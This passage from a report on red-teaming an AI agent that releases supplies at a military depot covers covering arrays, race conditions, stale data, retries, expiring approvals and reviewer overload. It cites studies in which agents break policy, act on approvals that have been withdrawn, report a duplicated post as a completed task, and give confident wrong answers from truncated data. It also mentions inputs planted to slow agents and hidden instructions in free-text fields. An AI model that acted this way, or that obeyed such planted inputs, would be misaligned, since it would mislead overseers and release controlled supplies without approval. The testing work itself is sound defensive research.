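Suppose a unit asks the depot for an ordinary radio when none are left. The outcome depends on whether the unit accepts substitutes, whether the available substitute is a controlled item (such as an encrypted radio), and whether the request is urgent. The agent correctly handles requests that meet any one or two of these conditions. But if a request meets all three, a controlled radio leaves the depot without anyone's approval.

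The fault comes from where the agent makes its checks. It checks the control status of the radio the unit asked for, finds that it is an ordinary item, and then swaps in the substitute. On the normal path, it also checks the substitute, and a controlled one goes to a reviewer. The urgent path has fewer checks, and whoever built it left out the check on the substitute.

The fault occurs only when all three conditions are present. If the unit refuses substitutes, the encrypted radio is not issued. If the substitute is another ordinary radio, it needs no approval, and if the request is routine, the second check catches the problem. Once someone finds the fault, adding that check to the urgent path would fix it.

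Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a closely related fault that they call threshold laundering. In one example, an insurer's software must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software reads a file showing $210,000, correctly decides not to refer the customer, and later adds a $75,000 claim from another document. Nothing checks the new total of $285,000 against the limit, so the customer gets an automatic quote. The paper offers worked examples but no experiment, so it explains how such faults arise but not how common they are.

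### Covering combinations with few tests

A team could test all eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts, but real requests vary in more ways. Suppose the team describes requests by ten factors, such as value, urgency, destination and stock level, and gives each factor four possible settings. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per run, testing each combination once would take about two years.

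Testers therefore often aim for t-way coverage instead, which means that every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so two-way coverage means covering 720 combinations. The same ten factors form 120 triples, each with 64 combinations of values, so three-way coverage means covering 7,680.

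These totals are manageable because every test sets all ten factors, and so covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. If tests never repeated a combination, 16 would cover every pair and 64 would cover every triple, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, covered all the triples in 151 tests, and estimated that random selection would need about 914.

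Mathematicians call such a test set a covering array. Here is a complete one that covers every pair for the radio request:

| Test | Substitute accepted? | Substitute controlled? | Urgent? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Refers the request, because the radio is out of stock |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Refers the request, because the radio is out of stock |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Releases the ordinary substitute |
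| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Checks the substitute and refers the request |

Any two of the three factor columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no. The agent behaves correctly in every test, but the fault occurs only when all three columns are yes, and no test includes that combination. The four combinations missing from the table also cover every pair, and a team that used those would have found the fault. Two-way coverage therefore finds this fault only by chance, while three-way coverage always includes the combination that causes it.

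Even that guarantee depends on how the team describes the request. The example assumed that the depot had run out of the ordinary radio and that the ordinary radio was uncontrolled. If the team also treats those two assumptions as factors, the fault appears only when five conditions hold together. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker give an array that covers every triple of ten yes-or-no factors in 13 tests. Those tests can include at most 13 of the 32 combinations of any five factors, so a team using the array could easily miss the fault.

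Adding factors requires relatively few extra tests, though. For 20 factors with five values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover combinations of three and 3,019 to cover combinations of four. Going from 20 factors to 30 raised the four-way figure by only 24%, to 3,749. A depot team that is unsure whether a factor matters should therefore usually include it, and reserve higher values of t, which require many more tests, for factors linked to serious harm. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that can build the arrays, including ACTS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes free.

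Quantities such as price have too many values to list, so testers use judgment to divide them into ranges and assume that the system treats every value in a range alike. For the depot's value limit, sensible choices might be $5,000, $49,999, $50,000 and $50,001.

### How many factors real failures have needed

The best evidence on how large t should be comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. The table combines their figures with later ones from NIST.

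| Software | Evidence | Share that pairs or single values would reveal | Larger combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% | Three recalls needed more than two conditions, and none needed more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Bug reports on early releases | More than 70% | No failure needed more than six |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | 93% | Triples raised the share to 98% |
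| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | 41 versions with planted faults | 53% | Five-way coverage found every fault |

An older study that Kuhn and colleagues cite tested software closer to a logistics agent. NASA's Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's activities without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two classes of bugs in its planner, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. Nobody tested larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues also give a military example, although a single input caused that failure. A zero in one database field of the USS Yorktown caused a division by zero, which crashed the network and disabled the ship.

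*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a longer guide with the same title as the 2008 article, concludes that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs and isn't enough for mission-critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, says that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. It recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, though this isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

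It would not be safe to treat six interactions as a fixed limit, and Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

The studies can count only failures that people noticed and explained, so a fault that needs eight conditions might never appear in them. The medical figures leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the records lacked enough detail.

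The data also come from programs in which a person wrote each condition into the code. A language model has no such list of conditions, so there is no obvious reason six factors should be enough to reveal its mistakes. The radio fault, however, comes from the ordinary software around the model, which determines what each path checks. The NIST results are a reasonable guide to faults of that sort.

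### Covering arrays and AI

Most attempts to apply these methods to AI concern image models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one method that covers combinations of objects in a picture and another that covers combinations of a network's internal neurons, which can take a lot of computing. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that such work has aimed to make tests varied rather than to predict how a model will behave under untested combinations. NIST (2024) has a project with Virginia Tech on combinatorial testing of AI-enabled systems. No published study appears to have used a covering array to test an agent that releases supplies.

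The most useful measurements come from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which asked four models questions about pictures. Wan and Wang damaged the picture, the question or both, for example by blurring the picture or adding typing errors to the question. For each question, they ran 40 tests with only the picture or only the question damaged and 400 with both damaged, so they knew which combinations caused failures and could compare ways of searching for them.

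Two Qwen models failed at least one combined test on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly in all 40 single tests. But they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests, so an average score would have made them look almost perfect.

Wan and Wang then allowed each search method 25 tests per question. Pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, compared with about 43% for random choice. Trying the most severe damage first found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests based on the combinations that had broken other models found about 80%.

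Pairwise arrays are still worth using, but this result is a reason not to rely on them alone. The failures tended to occur at particular combinations of four factors, which a pairwise array isn't designed to cover. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they answered questions rather than taking actions.

### What a list of factors leaves out

A covering array guarantees coverage only of the factors that testers list. The two "unit reassignments" that Richard and colleagues describe, one routine and one that exposed the main attack, could therefore pass for a single case. They note that listing units and data feeds doesn't solve this, because the list leaves out the reassignments that an agent could build from them. Adding the unit's current task and the time until the attack as factors would separate the cases, but the tester has to know enough about military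 operations to think of them.

At the depot, two requests for ten batteries might similarly match in price, urgency and control status, even though one would take the last batteries that fit a field hospital's ventilators. A logistician would probably add "who else depends on this item" to the list.

The possible entries in a free-text field are harder to list. The box for accepting substitutes has two values, but a clerk can leave it blank and write "anything that fits the mount will do" in the remarks, which the agent may read as permission to substitute. Testers can write several phrasings for each value and treat phrasing as another factor, but they will cover only a sample of what clerks might write. The text could also contain a hidden instruction, and Richard and colleagues warn that checks on format and permitted range don't show that such content is safe.

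An agent that chooses its own sources can leave another gap in test coverage. The team may set the catalogue to show that a substitute is controlled, but the agent may instead consult the compatibility table, which doesn't list control status. The test then appears to cover the value "controlled" even though the agent never read it. The team should therefore calculate coverage from the logs, counting what the agent read as well as what the scenario contained.

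Agents can make bad decisions when they can't see the deciding fact. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models broke policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases when they couldn't see the fact that made an action forbidden. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, found a much lower rate in simulated company tasks. Their six models took restricted actions in 10.3% of runs when the record that would settle the matter was missing, and in 3.5% when it clearly withheld permission. Much of the difference between the studies may come from their design, since the baseline prompts in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* left out the organisation's rules. In both studies, the tester learns something by removing a fact as well as by changing it, so "missing" should be one of the values for control status.

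### Order of arrival

Covering arrays usually treat each request as independent, but an agent working through a queue can be influenced by its earlier decisions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, using queues of ten items. In one example, the agent had to decide which old files to delete, and the seventh file was under a legal hold that forbade deleting it. In one version of the queue, the third file was ordinary. In the other, the third file had been under a similar hold that someone had since lifted, so the agent was right to delete it.

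All 13 models broke the rule more often after the correct deletion or its equivalent in other tasks, although the differences for two of the least affected models could be due to chance. The worst, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, broke it in 53% of runs, up from 5%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45.

The agents seem to have copied their earlier decision instead of checking the new item. When the researchers edited the history to show that the agent had skipped the third item, it became more likely to skip the seventh too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. All 13 models were small enough to run on one graphics processor. A larger model might be less prone to copying, but a depot with unreliable communications might well use a small one.

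The equivalent at the depot would be a request for an encrypted radio that the owners have removed from the controlled list, followed an hour later by a request for a similar radio that is still on it. The agent might handle the second request correctly when tested on it alone but get it wrong when it follows the first.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had warned that their approach might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. The 2010 guide has a chapter on arrays that cover orders of events, and Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025) return to the subject in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*. Ten requests can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but testing one list and its reverse is enough to put every pair of requests in both orders. Those two tests may miss faults that appear only when the two requests are next to each other, or when a third comes between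 them. Requests that arrive at the same moment need different tests.

### Split orders

A unit that wants $120,000 of generators could enter three orders of $40,000 on the same day. The agent compares each order with the $50,000 limit and releases all three. If the policy's owner has ruled that the limit applies to each day's total, the agent has released more than twice the permitted amount.

Kurady and colleagues call the general problem a cumulative sum violation. In their example, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and it makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. They compare this with banking rules against splitting up transactions, which also apply to a series of payments rather than a single one.

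The depot's reserve rule is less vulnerable to split orders because the stock record reflects what has already left. If the depot must keep 40 of its 60 fuel pumps in reserve, a unit that splits an order for 40 pumps into two orders of 20 will get only the first, provided the stock record is updated before the second check. But nothing keeps a running total of the value of orders, so a unit could also spread its $120,000 across generators, tyres and radios without coming near the reserve for any of them.

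Kurady and colleagues note that a system keeping a running total can add up the wrong orders if one customer has several identities. Two clerks in the same company might order through separate accounts, which the software would have to link. A unit may also split its orders unintentionally because it discovers three needs in one day, so the team should test honest sequences as well as dishonest ones.

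Agents also struggle with totals they can't verify. Of the 100 restricted actions that Zhao and Lin recorded with evidence missing, 61 came from four privacy tasks. Three of those tasks required a cumulative count, and the other required each person's consent. In one task, which depended on the total number of records sent abroad, the agents went ahead in 26 of 36 runs. Without the four tasks, the gap in the rate of restricted actions between runs with missing evidence and runs with a clear refusal shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Zhao and Lin picked out these tasks after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test, but it gives a depot team a good reason to try split orders with part of the day's record missing.

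### Structured factors, repeated runs and adaptive search

A team can use covering arrays alongside the alternatives. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from the testing of self-driving cars, where developers declare the conditions a car should handle and then sample from them systematically. They caution that military operations are harder to describe in advance than roads and weather. Still, the depot team can list the factors it knows about and state that its coverage figures apply only to that list.

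The team can also test more thoroughly where the harm is greater. The five conditions behind the radio fault have 32 combinations, so the team could test all of them and test only pairs or triples of conditions elsewhere. The same array could cover short queues by including the previous decision and the day's total as factors.

Repeating each test makes intermittent violations easier to catch. If a combination causes a violation one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. Ten runs reduce that chance to about 11%, if the runs are independent. Repeating all 32 combinations ten times takes 320 runs, and the 151-test array would take 1,510. A rule checker can check that many runs for missing approvals, though logisticians couldn't read them all.

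Adaptive search then uses what the team has learned to choose the next test. In test 3 in the table, an urgent request received an ordinary substitute. The result was correct, but a tester reading the log would see that the agent never checked the substitute's control status. The tester would then change the substitute to an encrypted radio and find the fault on the next run. So even a pairwise array can help testers find a three-way fault if they read the trajectories as well as the results.

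Records of earlier failures can guide the search too. Wan and Wang learned from other models which order to run tests in. With only ten tests per question, testing in that order found about 70% of the vulnerable Qwen questions, while starting with the most severe damage found about 30%. A depot testing its first agent has no such records, but it would have them by the time a supplier replaced the underlying model. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats the share of intended models tested as one of five measures of coverage, because the same agent can behave very differently with another model.

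More searching tends to bring diminishing returns. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) increased the number of test cases for tool-using agents from 10 to 100 and kept finding new unsafe patterns, but at a slowing rate. The team should also report its adaptive runs separately. It chose those tests because the agent looked likely to fail them, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail on an ordinary day.

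## How can the timing of events change a decision?

A depot can end up short of supplies because of when events happen, even if every fact the agent reads is true and every request is acceptable. This section uses "timing attack" to mean an attack that exploits when events occur. In cryptography, the term means inferring a secret from how long a computation takes.

Here too, the measurements come from civilian agents, mostly ones that shop, browse the web, or manage files and servers.

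### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose the depot holds 64 fuel pumps (eight days' supply) and must keep its usual reserve of 40. A truck company and an engineer unit each request 24 pumps (three days' supply). To save time, the depot's software runs a separate copy of the agent for each request.

| Time | Truck company's request | Engineers' request | Pumps in the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent reads the stock count, 64 | Agent reads the stock count, 64 | 64 (eight days) |
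| 10:00:05 | 64 − 24 = 40, so the check passes | 64 − 24 = 40, so the check passes | 64 (eight days) |
| 10:00:10 | Agent releases 24 | | 40 (five days) |
| 10:00:11 | | Agent releases 24 | 16 (two days) |

Both copies did the arithmetic correctly, and each release was worth $21,600, well under the $50,000 limit. If the agent had handled the requests one after the other, in either order, it would have released 24 pumps and referred the other request to a reviewer. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or speed of events when it should not.

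The stock record may then fail to show the shortage. If each copy subtracts 24 from the current record, the record correctly shows 16. But if each copy calculates a new total from the same starting figure and saves that total, the record shows 40 while the shelves hold 16. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this kind of race as one in which two agents read the same version of a record and both change it, without re-reading it after the first change. One change can then silently overwrite the other. As with split orders, separate checks can miss a combined limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share permission to buy a single item.

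*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Another had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the faulty version before the repair, so the copy ran the faulty version too. This took about eight seconds, and both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. Across ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data, agents with no coordination passed 13% of trials. Those workloads all involved conflicts, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

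Lyu and colleagues pass a run if the agents could have produced the same result by working one at a time, in some order. This test works well for the depot because nobody has to decide which unit deserved the pumps. Handling the two requests in turn always leaves 40 pumps, so a run that leaves 16 has failed.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger the fault by chance. If pump requests arrive at random about once an hour and the agent needs ten seconds for each, only about one request in 360 will have another arrive while the agent is working on it. The red team should therefore deliberately send requests together, trying many small differences in start time. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), current agent benchmarks don't test shared data under these conditions. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to take such conflicts more seriously,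 says that an overall success rate can't show whether agents failed because they lacked ability or because they interfered with each other.

### A gap between check and action

A single request can go wrong in a similar way. The agent reads a count of 64 pumps, and while it is deciding, a storekeeper hands 24 of them to a convoy at the gate. The agent then releases another 24 based on the outdated count. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Ordinary software can have it too, but language models lengthen the gap between check and use because they take time to reason. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between steps in a test with GPT-4o. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds.

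Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and judged that 56 could go wrong if someone changed the data between two steps. They report a much lower figure, 12%, for vulnerable sequences in the trajectories their agent executed. The 56 tasks are therefore more useful as a list of places to test than as a failure rate.

Jiang and colleagues tested how browser agents respond when a web page changes before they act. They ran ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. In one case, an item sold out after the agent had decided to buy it. In another, the agent was told to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed all nine cases in which a value changed or something expired. Three coped with changes in layout, such as a pop-up covering a button, because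 they identified buttons by name or code rather than by position on the screen.

The researchers then ran one agent ten times on each of the 14 cases. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, and the agent still failed every case at least once. Rechecking the page just before each action prevented all the failures, although a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action. The pages were built for the test and changed on a schedule designed to make the agents fail, so the results show that agents overlook such changes but not how often the changes would happen in practice.

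A tester can look for this fault at the depot by pausing the agent after it reads the stock count, changing the count, and letting the agent continue. The agent should detect the new figure and refer the request. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the stock of tyres, because an agent that refers a request after any change could overload the reviewers.

There is little research to build on. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 review, found only two papers on the gap between when something is checked and when it is used.

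### Stale data

Data are stale if they are already out of date when the agent uses them. A warehouse may send its counts only every few hours, or the agent may reuse a figure from earlier in its session without checking it again. The age of a count is a poor guide by itself to whether the error matters. If a warehouse normally issues eight pumps a day, a two-hour-old count is usually right to within one pump, but a single release of 24 pumps during those two hours would make it badly wrong.

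In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models look information up again when they should. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, and made three versions of each with different delays before the user's last question. Human judges decided whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed.

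Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, and with a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Timestamps made most models check more often, whether or not a check was needed. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, as if judging the age of the data by the number of messages. A short reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect, but detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models considerably. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

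The depot team can show the agent the same stock count with different ages, from one minute to two days. It can do this for fuel pumps and for generators, which rarely leave the depot. A sensible agent would recheck the pumps much sooner. In some runs the team should remove the date to see whether the agent treats an undated count as fresh.

### Late and repeated messages

Suppose the agent orders the release of 24 pumps and receives no confirmation. The order may have failed, or the network may have lost the confirmation after the warehouse released the pumps. If the agent repeats the order, the warehouse may release 48 pumps in total, but if it doesn't, a stranded unit may get none.

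Recent models can still get this wrong even when they are careful. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It checked the list of recent posts before trying again, but the original post was only delayed, so the announcement was published twice. Claude reported the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra published exactly once under the same type of fault. In another run, Claude attached a unique key to its post so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, and the retry did no harm. These are individual runs, so they don't show which model is more reliable.

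A key like this works only if the repeated order carries the same key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent may react to a timeout by changing its plan, for instance by splitting a request or using a different tool. At the depot, the agent might replace the order for 24 pumps with two orders for 12 each, which the warehouse would accept as new.

*RetryBench* (2026) describes a paired test from another benchmark, *Did It Happen?*, that would suit the depot. The agent gets the same response in two versions of a scenario, one in which the action went through and one in which it didn't. *RetryBench* also counts an unjustified retry as a fault even when it creates no duplicate, because the agent may have been lucky. The depot team could add confirmations with varying delays, requests that arrive twice, and a cancellation that arrives before the request it cancels.

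### Approvals that expire or outlive their reason

At nine o'clock a reviewer approves an encrypted radio for a patrol. At half past nine the commander cancels the patrol, and at ten the agent releases the radio. The approval is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it, but the patrol it was given for has been cancelled.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and notes that expiry times solve only part of the problem. An approval can stay valid after the task is over, or expire in the middle of a task that still matters. A convoy could leave with half its radios because the approval expired between two releases of equipment.

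*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what agents do when someone withdraws an approval. When the withdrawal came immediately before the agent's first change, models from the Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet families went ahead in all three of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit. When a notice of the withdrawal appeared as they checked the task's status, none of the four took an unauthorised action. The models obeyed a withdrawal they could see, but nothing made them check for one immediately before acting. The study also reports that the approval features in LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for running agents, don't reread the approval policy when an action runs.

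*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces how production agents store and reuse approvals. Testers can borrow its method, which is to approve an action and then repeat it with one detail changed at a time. At the depot, the team could change the unit, the quantity or the date, and see which changes make the agent ask again. The team should also cancel the patrol without cancelling the approval, and have a reviewer answer one second after a referral expires.

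### Inputs that slow the agent past a deadline

A correct decision can be useless if it comes too late. If the cargo list for tonight's aircraft closes at 6:00, pumps that the agent releases at 6:05 must wait for another flight.

Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) showed in *OverThink* that the material an agent reads can cause such delays. They placed decoy problems in text that reasoning models used as a source. On three sets of questions, the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates as it works) increased 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold. The answers stayed correct, so a test that scored only answers would not have detected the problem.

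Kumar and colleagues counted tokens rather than minutes, but more tokens generally take longer. If the depot agent normally needs 20 seconds, a 46-fold increase would take it to more than 15 minutes. The stock would then have far more time to change between the check and the release.

Retrying may not help a slow agent. Jiang and colleagues included a one-time password that expired before the agent could submit it. An agent that just requests another password can miss the new deadline too, and may never log in.

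Ordinary paperwork can also delay an agent, since a supplier might attach a 200-page catalogue or two documents that contradict each other. The team can test for this with long and confusing but harmless paperwork, and record each decision and how long it took. It should report the slowest cases, because an average of 20 seconds can hide a request that took 20 minutes. It should also check what the agent does when time runs out.

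### Broken communications

Most of these faults can appear without an attacker if the depot loses its network link for twenty minutes. The agent works from old stock counts and repeats orders whose confirmations went missing. Units that get no reply send their requests again, perhaps through a different clerk. A reviewer's message withdrawing an approval waits in a queue. When the link returns, the delayed messages all reach the agent at once, including requests that units sent minutes apart.

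Waller (2026), in *The Army doesn't need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture*, imagines a brigade spread over 200 kilometres. Its fuel use jumps, and two battalions separately send emergency requests over an intermittent network. The headquarters that must respond has incomplete information and few aircraft and trucks. Waller, a professor of supply chain management, expects duplicate orders, padded stocks and surges in deliveries. This is an opinion article, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires only that units act separately on partial information.

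An enemy could do more damage with a short, well-timed interruption than with a longer one. Imani and Lan (2026) argue this about teams of drones and other uncrewed systems in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*. They expect small disruptions to matter most when a team replans or hands over a task, because its members can end up working from incompatible information even if no component fails. They report no experiments.

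At the depot, losing the connection might matter most during a shift change or a stocktake. A red team should cut the link at those moments and also at random times. If only the cuts at those moments cause trouble, the owners know which periods to protect. If random cuts also cause trouble, the owners should expect it on any day with a bad connection.

### Taking the first offer

The order in which options arrive can also affect a choice, even when the facts stay the same. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and dealt with agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third.

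Bansal and colleagues report that a fast response gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in the least affected case in their own data, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Position in the search results mattered much less, and the leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of their order. The agents therefore seem to have stopped comparing once they had an acceptable offer.

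At the depot, a supplier might win an order for pumps by replying fastest, even with a worse price or a false delivery date. Taking the first offer can be the right choice, because a stranded convoy may be unable to wait. The test therefore needs a clearly better offer that arrives after the others but still in time, and the team should send the same offers in every order.

Later studies of newer models have looked mainly at the order in which options appear on a page, with mixed results:

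- Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose hotels. Five small ones took the first-listed option 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 weighed the options.
- Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among ten data tools. They took the first-listed tool 8% to 25% of the time when the descriptions differed, but 61% to 79% when sellers had copied each other until the descriptions looked alike.
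- Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs on a neutral shopping site. When the site promoted other products, the model stopped at the first of 88 pages in all 50 runs and never found the best one.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of revealing a fact late. When the full price appeared only on the product's own page, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra made a poor purchase in 35 of 60 runs. A supplier that mentions a delivery charge or a delay only in its last message might mislead a depot agent in the same way.

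Looking at more offers doesn't guarantee a better choice, either. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 acted as a seller and contacted an average of 1.1 buyers without reasoning and 3.8 with high reasoning. But with reasoning, it made its deal with the best buyer less often, 47% of the time compared with 69%. None of these studies repeated the test of arrival order, so it is unclear whether the newest models still favour the first offer they receive.

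### When automated systems react to each other

Timing faults can also spread from one system to another. This has happened in flash crashes, when automated trading programs react to each other so quickly that prices collapse before people can step in. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The philosopher David Danks notes in IEEE Spectrum that markets now have rules to limit the effect of such interactions. He asks whether defence systems could fall into similar feedback loops, but gives no example of one that has.

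In a logistics version, five depots might each have an agent that orders extra pumps when stocks fall elsewhere. One depot's large order lowers its neighbour's stock, so the neighbour's agent orders more, which lowers the stock at a third depot. Each agent follows its rules, but within minutes they have reserved far more pumps than any unit has asked for.

The comparison with finance is loose. Trading programs can buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second, while a truck takes hours, so people have more time to notice that too many trucks are leaving. The number of pumps and trucks also limits how far the loop can run. But agents can reserve stock and book up tomorrow's aircraft as fast as software runs, long before anything moves. Recovery is also harder in military logistics. An exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades, but nobody can pause a war, and pumps sent to the wrong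 base have to come back by road. However, traders compete, while the depots belong to one force that can give them all the same ordering rules.

A red team can't find this fault by testing one depot alone. It would have to simulate several depots together, cut the stock at one, and compare the resulting orders with what the units requested.

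## What happens when exceptions arrive faster than they can be handled?

An agent can respond correctly to every exception and still fail because there are too many of them. Suppose units send the depot 300 requests an hour, and the agent normally refers 10% of them, or 30, to reviewers. Then a parts catalogue goes offline. The agent can no longer confirm some stock numbers, so it refers 20% of requests. The reviewers now have twice as much work, even though units are sending no more requests and the agent is following its rules.

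As exceptions pile up, an agent can run out of computing time and retries for a case, or of alternatives such as another supplier, and reviewers can run out of time. An agent will usually try again, then try an alternative, and then ask a person, so reviewers get more cases when its retries or alternatives run out.

### Retries and computing time

Retrying makes sense if a fault is brief, such as a dropped connection, but not if it will last. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), baseline agents completed about half of the tasks in which a tool timed out, but none of those in which the tool kept returning rate-limit or authorisation errors, even with a larger budget.

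Agents still tend to repeat themselves. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents on one benchmark called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

Most toolkits for building agents let developers cap the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the cap out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Those 47 are under 1% of the projects, but the search could find only loops that are visible in the code. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as the model's output included another web search request. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, but doesn't estimate how common such overruns are. It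 notes that retries costing a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

For the depot, the money wasted by a request stuck in a loop probably matters less than the delay on the shared computer, where one such request can slow the others until they miss their deadlines. Capping the agent at, say, five attempts prevents this, but every case that reaches the cap becomes an exception and goes to a reviewer. A tester should therefore check where capped cases go as well as whether the cap works.

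### Alternatives that fail together

A depot may be able to buy fuel pumps from three suppliers, but if all three ship through the same port, one storm can stop them all. If five depots have the same list of suppliers, they may all turn to the same backup on the same morning and use up its stock.

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, shows how a fallback can make a shortage worse. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes automatic checks that reported working equipment as faulty. Software then took that equipment out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity, and engineers had to switch off the automatic response. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system holding account data sent it invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the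 site to bypass that system if a request failed, but not if the answer was wrong. A depot team should similarly test a backup supplier whose system wrongly lists every part as available, as well as one that doesn't reply.

An agent may also fail to use an available alternative. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, then made one of the tools fail. Every task had another route to the answer. When the system denied permission, the agents got the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, and in 78% they gave no answer or reported that they couldn't get one. When the system reported that something was missing, they succeeded in 59%. Perhaps the agents took a denial as an instruction to stop, which would be the right response for a controlled item. Either way, owners can't estimate the number of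 referrals by counting backup suppliers.

Some failures never reach a reviewer. When a tool returned only part of the data, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up the rows in a file that was cut off halfway and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Stronger models might do better, since the four models tested included two Llama models from 2024. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 1,920 trials, in which agents noticed explicit errors much more reliably than corrupted values. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts and recovered no better overall.

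A short queue may therefore mean that little is going wrong, or that the agent isn't noticing faults. A red team knows how many faults it has introduced, so it can compare that number with the number of referrals.

### The reviewers' queue

The depot's four reviewers together clear 40 cases an hour. If referrals rise from 30 to 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 60 cases after three hours. If referrals then fall back to 30 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only ten cases an hour. They need six more hours to clear it, so the delays last nine hours in total.

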